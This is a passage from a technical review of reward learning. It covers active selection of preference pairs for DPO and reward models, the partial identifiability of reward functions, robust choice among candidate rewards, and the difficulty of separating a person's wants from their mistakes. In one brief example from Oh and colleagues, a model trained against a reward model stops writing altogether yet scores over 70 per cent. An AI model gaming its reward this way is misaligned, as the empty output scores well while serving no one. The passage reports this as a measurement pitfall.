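Here $\pi$ is the current model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a copy of it from before training, and $\lambda$ sets the scale. The formula leaves out a term that depends only on the prompt, because that term cancels when an annotator compares two responses to the same prompt.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested active selection in online DPO with four models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. The current model wrote several responses to each prompt, and reward models and GPT-5 family models supplied the labels. The active method first kept the prompts on which the model's output varied most, then kept the response pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward.

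Neither step measures uncertainty about what people prefer. A model's output can vary widely because a prompt has many equally good answers, and a large implicit gap means the model already strongly favours one response.

The experiments covered 27 combinations of task, model and judge. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 and active selection in 10, but many of the differences were smaller than the variation between training runs. For the 7-billion-parameter model, with GPT-5 as both annotator and judge, training on random pairs gave a win rate of 54.7 per cent against the starting model. Training on actively chosen pairs gave 49.0 per cent, which is no improvement.

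Active selection sometimes prevented a collapse in general ability. On a harmlessness task, the model Gemma-2B lost an average of 9.6 percentage points on standard benchmarks when it trained on random pairs with one reward model as judge, and 12.4 with another. With active selection, it lost an average of no more than 0.4 points under either judge. The large average losses came from individual runs that failed badly. But on an instruction-following task, Gemma-2B lost more than 9 points with both random and active selection under one judge, and the model Llama-3.2-3B collapsed only with active selection under another.

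Selecting the pairs and training on them took 181 seconds per cycle with the active method, about 20 times as long as the 9 seconds with random pairs. The extra time may be acceptable if an expert has to provide each label, but only if the chosen labels are more useful than random ones, and in these experiments they generally were not. Oh and colleagues tested only one active method and no model above 7 billion parameters.

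### Pairs with a large difference in quality

Melikidze and colleagues compared more rules and used a far more varied set of responses. For each of about 60,000 prompts, 30 open models with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters each wrote a response. Each rule picked two of the 30, and a large language model judged which was better. The researchers used each rule's dataset to train an 8-billion-parameter language model with DPO and, separately, a new reward model.

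The rules differ in what they look for:

- **InfoMax** picks the pair whose outcome is most uncertain.
- **DTS** is double Thompson sampling, which looks for two responses that could each be the best.
- **DRTS** reverses one of the two draws, so it pairs a probable best response with a probable worst one.
- **DeltaUCB** picks the pair in which one response might plausibly beat the other by the most.
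- **DeltaQwen** always pairs a response from a large Qwen model with one from a small Qwen model, and assumes without asking that the large model's response is better.

The gains below are increases over the starting model's average benchmark score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rule | Judge's score for preferred and rejected responses (1 to 5) | Gain, language model | Gain, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
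| Random | 4.52 and 3.56 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax | 3.67 and 3.16 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| DTS | 4.86 and 4.58 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| DRTS | 4.75 and 1.97 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.71 and 2.11 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| DeltaQwen | 4.55 and 2.92 | 0.137 | 0.100 |

Choosing the most uncertain pairs led to a worse language model than choosing at random. Melikidze and colleagues found that InfoMax mostly picked responses from small, older models, because their scores varied widely, while large models nearly always scored close to the maximum. As a result, the preferred responses used in DPO training were mediocre. DTS usually picked two excellent responses, but the model learned little from the difference between them.

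The language model did better with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from DRTS or DeltaUCB, which select pairs with large gaps, than with 60,000 random pairs. Much of this difference comes from AlpacaEval 2, one of the four benchmarks, but without it DRTS would still lead random selection, 0.083 to 0.036.

The saving was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 actively chosen pairs to match the original dataset. The final advantage over random pairs is also less certain. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated the selection with five random seeds, the average reward-model gains were 0.277 for DRTS and 0.282 for DeltaUCB, about the same as the 0.278 for random pairs. Part of the drop may come from different training settings, some of which the researchers tuned separately for reward models. The language models' gains stayed much closer to their earlier values, at 0.114 for DRTS and 0.101 for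 DeltaUCB.

Saving labels required a lot of computing, because all 30 models had to answer every prompt. Melikidze and colleagues obtained competitive results with only the five largest and five smallest models, which would reduce the computing considerably.

### Choosing pairs by their gradients

Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, derive an uncertainty score from the language model itself, without extra heads. The gradient of a response's implicit reward describes how that reward would change if the model's parameters changed slightly. Let $g$ be the difference between the gradients of the two responses. The learner picks the pair with the highest

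$$\sqrt{g^\top V^{-1} g}, \qquad V = \sum_{\text{labelled pairs}} g\,g^\top$$

The matrix $V$ records which directions in parameter space earlier labels have covered. A pair scores highly if its label would give information about a direction those labels have barely covered. A full gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters, so the learner uses gradients for only a small set of adjustable parameters and compresses each gradient to 8,192 numbers. It also scales all gradients to the same norm, since their original norm varies with the length of the text.

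Lin and colleagues tested three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters on summarising posts and answering questions at length. In each round, the current model wrote three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 3,000 pairs, and the learner chose 50 for labelling. A reward model trained on human comparisons supplied the labels and graded the results. Selecting pairs by the gradient score generally led to higher average rewards than random selection or two earlier active methods. The paper plots its results as curves and gives no single figure for the number of labels saved.

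One of the earlier methods selects pairs with a large gap in implicit reward, and Oh and colleagues tested a method closely based on it. Here too, selecting for a large gap did worse than random selection on Llama-2-7B. Lin and colleagues suggest that a large gap is useful early on, when the model is often confidently wrong. Later, the model already ranks most large-gap pairs correctly, so labelling them adds little. They also expect selection methods to perform more alike when models are larger or labels are very noisy.

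### Why the results differ

| Study | Candidate responses | Selection rule | Trained on the labels | Result against random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asghari and colleagues | 16 from the current model | Most disagreement | Reward model and language model | Higher win rate |
| Oh and colleagues | Several from the current model | Varied output, then largest implicit gap | Language model | No consistent difference |
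| Melikidze and colleagues | 30 from different models | Largest plausible gap | Language model | Much higher benchmark scores |
| Melikidze and colleagues | 30 from different models | Most uncertain outcome | Language model | Lower benchmark scores |
| Melikidze and colleagues | 30 from different models | Most uncertain outcome | Reward model | About equal |
| Lin and colleagues | 3 from the current model | Least explored gradient | Language model | Higher average reward |

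The well-known tenfold saving does not appear in this table because it was measured against offline training. Oh and colleagues used online training for random selection too, which leaves less to gain from choosing pairs.

The candidate pool affects which rule works. Looking for large gaps is effective when the pool contains both excellent and terrible responses. When Melikidze and colleagues restricted the pool to the 15 largest models, performance dropped substantially. Responses from a single model are likely to be more alike, and in Oh and colleagues' experiments the model being trained also had to estimate the gaps. Looking for uncertainty is riskier in a very mixed pool, because it favors responses from erratic models, which are poor examples to learn from. This danger is smaller when all candidates come from the current model, as in the experiments by Asghari and Lin and their colleagues.

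The purpose of the labels also matters. Large gaps have worked well, but Zhao and Jun recommend asking about near-ties because their goal is to predict the preferred response in every pair. They object to judging a reward model only by whether it finds the best response, since it may still confuse the second-best with the third. If a learner already knows that one response is far better, a label on that pair tells it almost nothing about the person's preferences, but DPO can still benefit from the pair as a clear example of what to write and what to avoid. This explanation fits the results, although no study has varied the pool, the rule and the training method one at a time.

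None of these experiments collected new labels from people. The judge that Melikidze and colleagues used agreed with human annotators on 62.7 per cent of the comparisons in one benchmark. Human annotators also differ from one another, and Zhou and Biyik found no advantage for active selection in their control tasks when the labels were crowd-sourced. A developer using human annotators could therefore save less.

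### Win rates and uncertainty about the reward

A win rate is the average chance that a judge prefers the trained model's responses to the starting model's. It can rise even if the learner finds out nothing about what people want. In one example from Oh and colleagues, Gemma-2B gradually stopped writing as it trained against a reward model. After 500 steps, all 16 sampled responses were empty, yet the win rate according to that reward model was above 70 per cent.

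Benchmark scores can also improve without any new information about preferences. DeltaQwen used no preference queries, yet it produced the best language model in Melikidze and colleagues' main comparison. The reward model trained on the same pairs was the worst in the comparison, which suggests that the language model learned good writing habits from the examples and that the pairs contained little information about preferences in general.

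Asghari et al., Melikidze et al. and Lin et al. all estimate uncertainty to choose pairs, but their main results are win rates, benchmark scores and average rewards. They do not report how far uncertainty about the reward fell. Oh et al. do not estimate it.

A reward model's accuracy on new comparisons comes closer to measuring what the learner knows. Melikidze and colleagues' reward-model benchmark is one such test. Cercola and colleagues also measured accuracy, using a small language model with 70 million parameters, with another reward model as the annotator. With 1,400 labels, the best of five settings of their method predicted 59.7 per cent of new choices correctly, compared with 56.1 per cent for random pairs. With 3,500 labels, the best of the five reached 63.5 per cent and random pairs 54.9 per cent, but these figures came from a single run. A version that selected pairs only for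 uncertainty reached 59.6 per cent with 1,400 labels and 58.7 per cent with 3,500.

Accuracy does not show whether a learner's uncertainty is justified, because it counts predictions of 51 per cent and 99 per cent as equally correct. Asghari and colleagues' simulator assigns a known reward to every response, so researchers could test the uncertainty directly by counting how often the true choice probability falls within the range that the 100 versions predict. Bajgar and colleagues did a similar check of QVIRL's intervals against the true rewards of gridworld cells. With human annotators, the true probability is unknown, and estimating it would require many answers to the same question.

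## Ambiguity that remains when the model of the human is correct

Some uncertainty about a reward function would survive even if a person answered every available query thousands of times and made mistakes exactly as the learner assumes. Suppose that under two reward functions, $r_1$ and $r_2$, every answer to every available query has the same probability. Each answer then multiplies the probabilities of both by the same factor, so the ratio between them never changes:

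$$\frac{P(r_1 \mid D)}{P(r_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(r_1)}{P(r_2)}$$

If these are the only candidates and the learner starts with even odds, one bit of uncertainty remains permanently. A better acquisition function cannot help, because every query has an information gain of zero. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that no estimation method can use demonstrations to distinguish two rewards that produce the same distribution of data.

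The posterior's entropy therefore cannot fall below a certain level, so a learner that keeps asking queries until the entropy is nearly zero may never stop. Whether this matters depends on what the reward function will be used for.

### Whether the data are enough for the task

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, compare what a source of data leaves open with what the intended use can tolerate. Let $f(r)$ be the data that a person with reward function $r$ would provide in unlimited quantity. Let $g(r)$ be what the learner wants to compute from the reward, such as an optimal policy. The data are sufficient if

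$$f(r_1) = f(r_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(r_1) = g(r_2)$$

for every pair of reward functions. In the earlier mud example, an expert who never errs takes a 3-point detour whether the mud is worth −4 or −90. This is enough information for a learner that will walk across the same board. It is not enough on a board where the detour costs 20 points, because the best route there is through the mud in one case and around it in the other.

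Processing the data cannot remove this ambiguity, because anything the learner computes from $f(r)$ is at least as ambiguous as $f(r)$. A second source of data can help if it distinguishes rewards that the first does not.

Skalse and colleagues describe each ambiguity by the changes to the reward that would leave the data the same. Two kinds of change, potential shaping and redistribution over next states, account for most of the ambiguity that remains after learning from demonstrations and comparisons.

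### Potential shaping

To shape a reward, pick any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state, called its potential, and change the reward for each step from $s$ to $s'$ as follows:

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Andrew Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policies the same under any dynamics, as Cao and colleagues recount. This kind of shaping assigns each state a number, called its potential, and adds to the reward for each step the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the current one. States that end an episode must have a potential of zero.

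Suppose a robot walks from a hall through a corridor to a kitchen, with a discount factor of 0.9. The corridor has a potential of 10 and everywhere else has a potential of zero. The step into the corridor then earns an extra $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ points, and the step out of it earns 10 points less. Because the loss comes one step later, it counts for only 9 points at the time of the first step, and the total is unchanged:

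$$9 - 0.9 \times 10 = 0$$

The robot cannot keep the 9 points by staying in the corridor. Each step it waits there adds 9 and subtracts 10, for a net loss of 1. If it waits forever, these losses add up to $0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 9$ points.

The same cancellation happens along any path $\xi$ of $n$ steps from $s_0$ to $s_n$, where only the two ends matter:

$$r'(\xi) = r(\xi) + \gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

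On an endless path, $\gamma^n$ shrinks to zero. The returns of all complete paths from the same starting state therefore change by the same amount, and the person's choices among those paths stay the same.

### Redistribution over next states

Suppose an action leads to one of two outcomes with equal probability. One reward function assigns them 0 and 2, and another assigns them 2 and 0. The expert chooses before knowing which outcome will follow, so only the average reward affects the choice. That average is 1 under both reward functions, so demonstrations are identical under both.

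If the dynamics change so that the action leads to the first outcome 90 per cent of the time, its average value is 0.2 under one reward function and 1.8 under the other. Offered a certain 0.5 points instead, a person with the first reward function should now refuse the gamble, while a person with the second should still take it. The learner could not tell from the demonstrations which person it was watching.

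Skalse and colleagues call any change that preserves the average reward of every action "$S'$-redistribution", and they prove that its effect in a new environment can be arbitrarily large. With outcomes worth 124.75 and −122.75, for example, the action would still be worth 1 under the old dynamics but 100 under the new ones. Demonstrations from the old environment alone put no limit on the value of an action whose dynamics have changed.

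The theorem allows rewards of any size, so its conclusion is more pessimistic than many real problems warrant. If the learner knows that each outcome is worth between 0 and 2, the action's new value must lie between 0.2 and 1.8. With the same bounds, if the chance of the first outcome rises only from 50 to 51 per cent, the new value must lie between 0.98 and 1.02, so the ambiguity hardly matters.

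Unlike demonstrations, a direct comparison of the two outcomes would show which one the person prefers. Redistribution is therefore a good reason to add comparisons to demonstrations if the learner is likely to act under different dynamics.

### What each kind of answer leaves open

Skalse and colleagues work out what ambiguity each source of data leaves about the reward in a single environment, assuming unlimited data and a known $\beta$. A fragment is any finite stretch of a path, and a full path runs from a starting state to the end.

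| What the learner observes | What stays open | Enough to find an optimal policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | Yes |
| Boltzmann-rational policy | Potential shaping and redistribution | Yes |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | At least the scale; in some environments, everything except the order of single-step rewards and which of them are above, below or equal to zero | Not always |
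| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Nothing | Yes |
| Noiseless comparisons of full paths | At least the scale, and shaping with equal potentials in all starting states | Not always |
| Noisy comparisons of full paths | Shaping with equal potentials in all starting states | Yes |

The table leaves out steps that are impossible or that the agent can never reach, since these sources generally reveal nothing about their rewards.

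The result in the first row relies on the assumption that the expert takes each optimal action some of the time. This rules out the all-zero reward, under which every action is optimal and the expert would therefore take every action in every state. Without the assumption, the all-zero reward remains possible, as it does for Amin and Singh.

Observing an expert's paths can also leave more ambiguity about the reward than knowing its whole policy. A perfect expert never enters some states, and the rewards there could be anything that would not have made entering worthwhile. A Boltzmann-rational expert occasionally takes every action, so it eventually reaches every reachable state. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result for such experts to much more general state and action spaces, including continuous ones. In its setting, demonstrations identify the reward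 up to potential shaping and changes to rewards in places the expert has zero probability of visiting.

Comparisons of fragments can distinguish rewards that differ by potential shaping, because a fragment can end partway through a trajectory. If a clip ends in the corridor, it includes the extra 9 points but not the later loss. Skalse and colleagues also allow comparisons between one step and an empty fragment, which has a total of zero, so the answers reveal each step's reward directly. It is hard to imagine asking a person whether they prefer a single step to nothing.

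If the learner shows only clips of equal length, adding the same constant to the reward for every step raises both totals equally, so the learner cannot infer the constant from the human's answers. The constant matters when the agent can end the trip. In the earlier gridworld, the reward is −1 for an ordinary cell and 100 for the goal. If the learner's estimates are all 20 points too high, wandering forever appears to be worth $19/(1-0.9) = 190$ points and stepping into the goal only 120, so the agent will avoid the goal.

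### Why noisy answers can reveal more than perfect ones

A person who makes mistakes can reveal more than a person who never does. Suppose each trip ends with one of three outcomes, worth 0, 1 and 3 under one reward function and 0, 1 and 1.5 under another. A person who never errs ranks the outcomes the same way under both, but the best action can depend on the size of the rewards. An even chance of the worst and best outcomes is worth 1.5 on average under the first reward function and 0.75 under the second, so it is better than getting the middle outcome for certain only under the first.

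With Boltzmann noise and $\beta = 1$, a person prefers the best outcome to the middle one 88 per cent of the time under the first reward and 62 per cent under the second. If $p$ is the share of answers that favour outcome A over outcome B, the learner can work back to the difference in reward:

$$r(A) - r(B) = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The mistakes are informative because their frequency depends on how much is at stake. If the person instead gave the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time on every question, $p$ would be 0.9 for both rewards, and the answers would again reveal only the order. Skalse and colleagues warn that the result relies heavily on the precise form of the noise.

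The method also requires the exact value of $p$. If 88 out of 100 independent answers favour the best outcome, the difference in reward could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.4 to 2.6 points. The method is impractical for large differences, because a person would prefer the worse of two outcomes 10 points apart only about once in 22,000 answers.

If $\beta$ is unknown, the learner cannot determine the scale of the rewards. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparison probabilities alone also cannot separate a person's reward from their attention to the options and their default choices. Much of what the learner infers about the size of rewards from noisy answers therefore comes from the assumed model of mistakes.

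Asking about gambles is a safer way to learn how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose the worst outcome is worth 0 and the middle one is worth 1. If the person prefers an even chance of the worst and best outcomes to getting the middle one for certain, the best outcome must be worth more than 2. Skalse and colleagues prove, without assuming any pattern of mistakes, that error-free preferences over gambles on full paths leave only the reward's scale and potential shaping undetermined.

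### What changing the environment can resolve

Amin and Singh proved that a learner who can choose the dynamics freely can identify a reward up to its scale and an added constant. Yet potential shaping changes the reward without changing behaviour under any dynamics. Both results hold because they make different assumptions about what the reward can depend on.

In an earlier example, a person preferred the door to the library by 4.5 points, and the learner could find out whether the person valued the door or the library by changing where the door led. But suppose one person earns 5 points for every step that begins in the library and another earns 4.5 for every step that ends there. With a discount factor of 0.9, 5 points on the next step are worth 4.5 now, so the two people behave identically in every building. Their rewards differ by potential shaping, with a potential of 5 for the library.

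The second person's reward depends on where a step leads. Amin and Singh consider only rewards that depend on a single state, so they don't need to distinguish this person from the first. If rewards can depend on the transition, including the next state, an experimenter who can freely choose the dynamics can remove the ambiguity caused by redistribution but never the ambiguity caused by potential shaping.

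Rewards that depend on the state and action, which Cao and colleagues study, are an intermediate case. In a single environment, shaping can credit an action with the value of the state it leads to, but the shaped reward no longer explains the human's behavior in an environment where the action leads to a different state. Observing the human in two sufficiently different environments therefore identifies the reward up to a constant. According to *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022), two environments are not enough when shaping the reward with one potential in the first gives the same result as shaping it with another potential in the second.

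| What the reward can depend on | Open after one environment | Open after freely chosen dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| State | A constant, and sometimes more | A constant |
| State and action | One number per state | A constant |
| State, action and next state | Potential shaping and redistribution | Potential shaping |

The table assumes a noisy expert with a known $\beta$, which fixes the scale that Amin and Singh's error-free expert leaves open.

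When the reward depends only on the state, Cao and colleagues show that one environment is sometimes enough to identify it up to a constant. In a deterministic environment, two states are linked if the agent can move to either of them from the same state. If a chain of these links connects all the states, a noisy expert's behaviour identifies the reward up to a constant. This condition fails on a chessboard where every move goes to a neighbouring square, because the agent always alternates between white and black. With a discount factor of 0.9, adding 9 points to every white square and subtracting 10 from every black one never changes the expert's behaviour. If the agent may also stand still, it can choose between a white square and a black one, and this ambiguity disappears.

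If the discount factor changes, potential shaping can change which behavior is optimal, even for rewards on transitions. With a factor of 0.8, shaping would add $9 - 0.8 \times 10 = 1$ point to the trip through the corridor, making that route more attractive. But a learner usually cannot change how much a person cares about the future, even if it can move walls.

A deadline may be more practical. If the trip ends as soon as the robot enters the corridor, no later loss cancels the 9 points. Cao and colleagues prove that a known deadline can identify a reward on states and actions up to a constant, provided the reward does not depend on how much time remains. The learner must also see how the expert behaves with each number of steps left and know the value of finishing in each state. In a deterministic environment where the agent can stand still at the start and reach every state within $d$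 steps, a deadline of $d+1$ steps is long enough. For an agent starting in the corner of an 8-by-8 board, $d$ is 14, so 15 steps are enough.

### When the remaining ambiguity is harmless

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order if and only if they differ by potential shaping, redistribution and positive scaling. The ambiguity that remains after observing a Boltzmann-rational policy therefore does not affect the ranking of policies if the agent acts in the same environment with the same discount factor.

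An error-free expert's policy shows which policy is best but usually not how the other policies rank. Suppose three actions are worth 10, 9 and 0 under one reward and 10, 0 and 9 under another. The expert takes the first action either way. If training stops short of the optimum and the agent takes the second action, it loses 1 point under the first reward and 10 under the second.

Each kind of ambiguity becomes harmful under different conditions:

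- Redistribution matters when the dynamics change.
- Potential shaping matters when the discount factor changes or the agent does not plan far enough ahead. An agent that looks only one step ahead would walk into the corridor for the 9 points.
- Scale matters when the learner weighs the reward against something else, such as the cost of taking up a person's time with another question.

To measure how much a difference between two rewards matters, Skalse and Abate propose a family of distances called STARC. The calculation first removes the effects of shaping and redistribution, for example by replacing each reward with

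$$c(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[r(s,a,s') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma\,V^\pi(s')\big]$$

for some fixed policy $\pi$, where $V^\pi(s)$ is the value of state $s$ under that policy. Shaping lowers every $V^\pi(s)$ by $\Phi(s)$, which exactly cancels the terms it adds to the reward. The next step divides the result by its overall size to remove the scale, and the last measures the distance between the two standardised rewards. If this distance is small, then moving to a policy that the learned reward ranks at least as high can cost only a small share of the true reward's range. The guarantee applies to one environment at a time, so two rewards can have a distance of zero under the old dynamics and a large one under the new.

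Another response is to choose a convention. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) describes how a normalisation picks one reward from all those that would produce the same behaviour. One option is to use the logarithm of the expert's choice probabilities as the reward, as if the expert never thought beyond the next step. In the library example, this would assign all 4.5 points to the door and lead to the wrong prediction that a person who likes the library would still use the door if it led to the kitchen. Cao and colleagues point out that many IRL methods tacitly make this assumption.

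A learner can also try to identify only part of the reward. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), for example, the target is the part of a player's reward that matters strategically.

### Choosing robustly among the rewards that remain

If the best action differs among the remaining rewards, a learner with a posterior can choose the action that is best on average. But when rewards produce identical data, their relative weights in this average come entirely from the prior, and further answers cannot correct them.

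Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, instead prepare for the worst case. Let $C$ be the consistent set and $L(r,x)$ the loss from choosing $x$ if the true reward is $r$. The learner chooses

$$x^* = \arg\min_x\; \max_{r \in C}\; L(r,x)$$

When $x$ is a policy and the loss is regret, this is the minimax regret rule that Regan and Boutilier use. Lazzati and Metelli extend the rule to other tasks, such as predicting how strongly a person prefers one policy to another. They call the worst-case loss of the best choice the "uninformativeness" of the data for the task.

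In the redistribution example, the gamble is worth 0.2 or 1.8 after the dynamics change, and the alternative is a certain 0.5. A learner could end up 0.3 points worse off by gambling or 1.3 points worse off by refusing, so if it must pick one, it should gamble. It can make this choice without finding out which outcome the person prefers.

This approach also measures how serious a gap is, whereas the test by Skalse and colleagues gives only a yes or no. Suppose three actions are worth 1, 0 and 0 under one reward and 0.9, 1 and 0 under another. The data fail the test because the best action differs, yet always taking the first action loses at most 0.1 points. Taking the first action with probability 10/11 and the second with probability 1/11 lowers the worst-case expected loss to about 0.09. Lazzati and Metelli suggest choosing each of these two actions half the time in this example, but that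 would lose 0.5 points under the first reward.

The robust estimate need not match any reward that could be true. If the learner knows that one outcome is worth 2 and the other 0, but not which is which, its safest estimate is 1 for each. This is certainly wrong, but only by 1 point per outcome, whereas guessing which outcome is worth 2 could be wrong by 2 points per outcome.

Lazzati and Metelli tested their algorithm Rob-ReL on a simulated three-lane road, where a person named Alice values passing a ball at 0.7, a square at 0.1 and a triangle at 0.2. The algorithm had to predict how much more she would value always steering right than always steering left. Its feedback was one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of paths. Rob-ReL found the smallest and largest differences possible under any reward consistent with this feedback, which were −0.62 and 1.02, and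 predicted the midpoint.

The prediction was 0.2, with a guaranteed error of at most 0.82. The true difference was 0.39, so the actual error was 0.19. A learner that picked an arbitrary consistent reward could have been wrong by as much as 1.64. But the range of possible differences includes zero, so the feedback did not even determine which policy Alice preferred.

More feedback could narrow this range, because Alice could reveal much more than she has in six answers. To find out how much of the range is permanent, the learner would have to recalculate it for the rewards that unlimited answers to its available queries could not distinguish. If that range were still too wide for the task, the learner would need a different kind of query.

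## What happens when the model of the human is unknown or wrong

The ambiguity described so far remains even if the learner has an exact model of how a person's rewards lead to their answers, and nobody has such a model of real people. The learner must assume something about how people choose in order to infer what they want. If that assumption is wrong, the learner can become certain of a false reward function, and choosing its own queries can make the mistake worse.

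### One behaviour, many combinations of wants and mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split a person into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which is the procedure, biases included, that turns the person's wants into behaviour. The learner sees only the resulting policy and has to work out both parts:

$$\pi = p(R)$$

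Every reward function is provably compatible with every policy. For any reward function $R$ and policy $\pi$, at least one planner produces $\pi$ from $R$, namely the one that ignores $R$ and always outputs $\pi$.

The most troubling alternative reverses everything. Let $-p$ be the planner that does with any reward function what $p$ would do with its negative. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

If $p$ maximises $R$, then $-p$ minimises $-R$. A person who loves the library and acts sensibly behaves exactly like a person who hates it and always does what is worst for them. A learner that picks the wrong explanation will try to bring about what the person least wants.

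The Bradley-Terry model has the same symmetry, because changing the sign of both $\beta$ and the rewards leaves the probability of every answer unchanged. The learner therefore can't determine from the answers alone that people tend to choose what they prefer, and has to assume it by taking $\beta$ to be positive.

Changing the environment does not help the learner distinguish a sensible person who loves the library from a perverse one who hates it. If the learner swaps the doors in the hall, both still go to the library. Amin and Singh's method eliminates a reward function by finding an environment in which it would lead to different behaviour, and no such environment exists here.

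The ambiguity is harmless if the learner only has to predict what the person will do, but the possible loss is very large if it has to act on the person's behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues which implies that, for any policy the learner adopts, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half the greatest regret possible.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

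Scientists often choose among explanations that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest program that outputs them, which is their Kolmogorov complexity. They then describe three absurd explanations of a person's behaviour:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner just outputs the behaviour.
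- The person gets a reward of 1 for whatever action they actually take and 0 for any other, and always picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person has the negative of that reward function and always picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

A program that outputs a planner and a reward function needs only one more short step to produce the behaviour, so no explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour. Constructing any of the three absurd explanations from the behaviour takes only a few extra lines, so they are all close to the minimum length.

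They argue that a sensible explanation is probably longer because it must also specify the person's mistakes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation would have to specify how much of each price was due to bias.

This part of the argument is informal and open to a good objection. The shortest program for a person's behaviour might apply their real planner to their real reward function. The absurd explanations must each include a program for the behaviour, so they would then be slightly longer than the sensible one, and a preference for simplicity would favour the true explanation. However, the shortest program may not take this form, since the brain need not contain a separate component that stores rewards.

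The objection is weaker against the reversed explanation. Adding two minus signs takes very little code, so $(p, R)$ and $(-p, -R)$ are about equally simple. A standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit of length. If the minus signs add ten bits, the sensible explanation starts out about 1,000 times as probable as its reverse. However, the number of bits depends on the programming language, and no observation of behaviour can change the ratio.

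### Assumptions that separate wants from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. They point out that people constantly judge what others want and often agree, so people must already share such assumptions. The practical task is to find a small set that is enough for a learner.

Asking people directly what they want provides useful evidence, but the learner still has to assume that they usually describe their wishes sincerely and accurately. For example, someone may say that they would be exercising instead of watching television if they were more sensible. Speaking is also behaviour, so the perverse planner could produce the same sentence. The assumption is much weaker than assuming that people always act rationally, but it still does not follow from the data.

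Looking inside the decision procedure might also help. In an example from the paper's appendix, Alice holds a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and judge from his confidence that he will. The two reward functions are exact opposites, yet both lead her to call. If Alice were a program, its code would show whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But a reader would need to know what the variables stood for, and nobody can yet read a human brain in this way.

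### Learning people's biases from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how much a learner can infer from a few weak assumptions. They trained a neural network to imitate the demonstrator's planner, then searched for rewards that would make the network reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour.

"On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference" assumes that a demonstrator plans in the same way in similar environments. That assumption alone cannot distinguish a demonstrator who maximises $R$ from one who minimises $-R$, so each of the paper's two methods adds another. One method assumes that the rewards for some tasks are known and first learns the planner from those tasks. The other assumes that the demonstrator is nearly rational. It starts with a network trained to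 plan optimally, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together.

The demonstrators were 12 simulated agents on 14-by-14 boards. One was optimal, and five had a bias such as short-sightedness or overconfidence about where a move would lead. The other six were the same agents with Boltzmann errors added. The table gives the average share of the maximum reward that an agent earned by planning with the inferred rewards.

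| How the learner modelled the demonstrator | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Network that assumes an optimal demonstrator | 67% |
| Network that assumes a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator | 80% |
| Network trained on tasks with known rewards | 90% |
| Network that starts near optimal and adapts | 86% |
| Network that adapts from a random start | 3% |

The last row agrees with the theory. Without an assumption about how rational the demonstrator was, the learner gained almost nothing from the data.

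Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit of learning biases was much smaller than the loss from using a neural network as the planner. With an optimal demonstrator, an exact planning algorithm obtained 98 per cent of the maximum reward, compared with about 87 per cent for the learned planners. In their appendix, the exact algorithm also did well with all the biased demonstrators that made no random errors, probably because most of them still reached the best location. But it obtained only 9 per cent when an otherwise optimal demonstrator made Boltzmann errors. Learning the planner therefore worked less well than making a nearly correct assumption about the demonstrator, but far better than making a badly wrong one. It also required 8,000 demonstrated policies, far more than any person could provide.

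A bias can even make behaviour more informative if the learner knows about it. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a hole regardless of how they value two nearby rewards, so their path does not show which one they prefer. An optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward.

### How the learner becomes sure of a false reward

Most learners assume a specific planner, such as a Boltzmann-rational one, but people may not fit it. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student misjudged how long the paper would take, but a learner that assumes the student overvalues short-term rewards may infer that they enjoy long nights of writing.

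The choice of queries can make such an error worse. Suppose a robot is learning how much a person values distance from a bystander, and its model assumes that every extra metre is worth the same amount, $w$. In fact, the person values each of the first two extra metres at 3 points and doesn't care about any beyond that. The robot's everyday choices involve one extra metre, but its questions can involve up to ten, and $\beta$ is 1.

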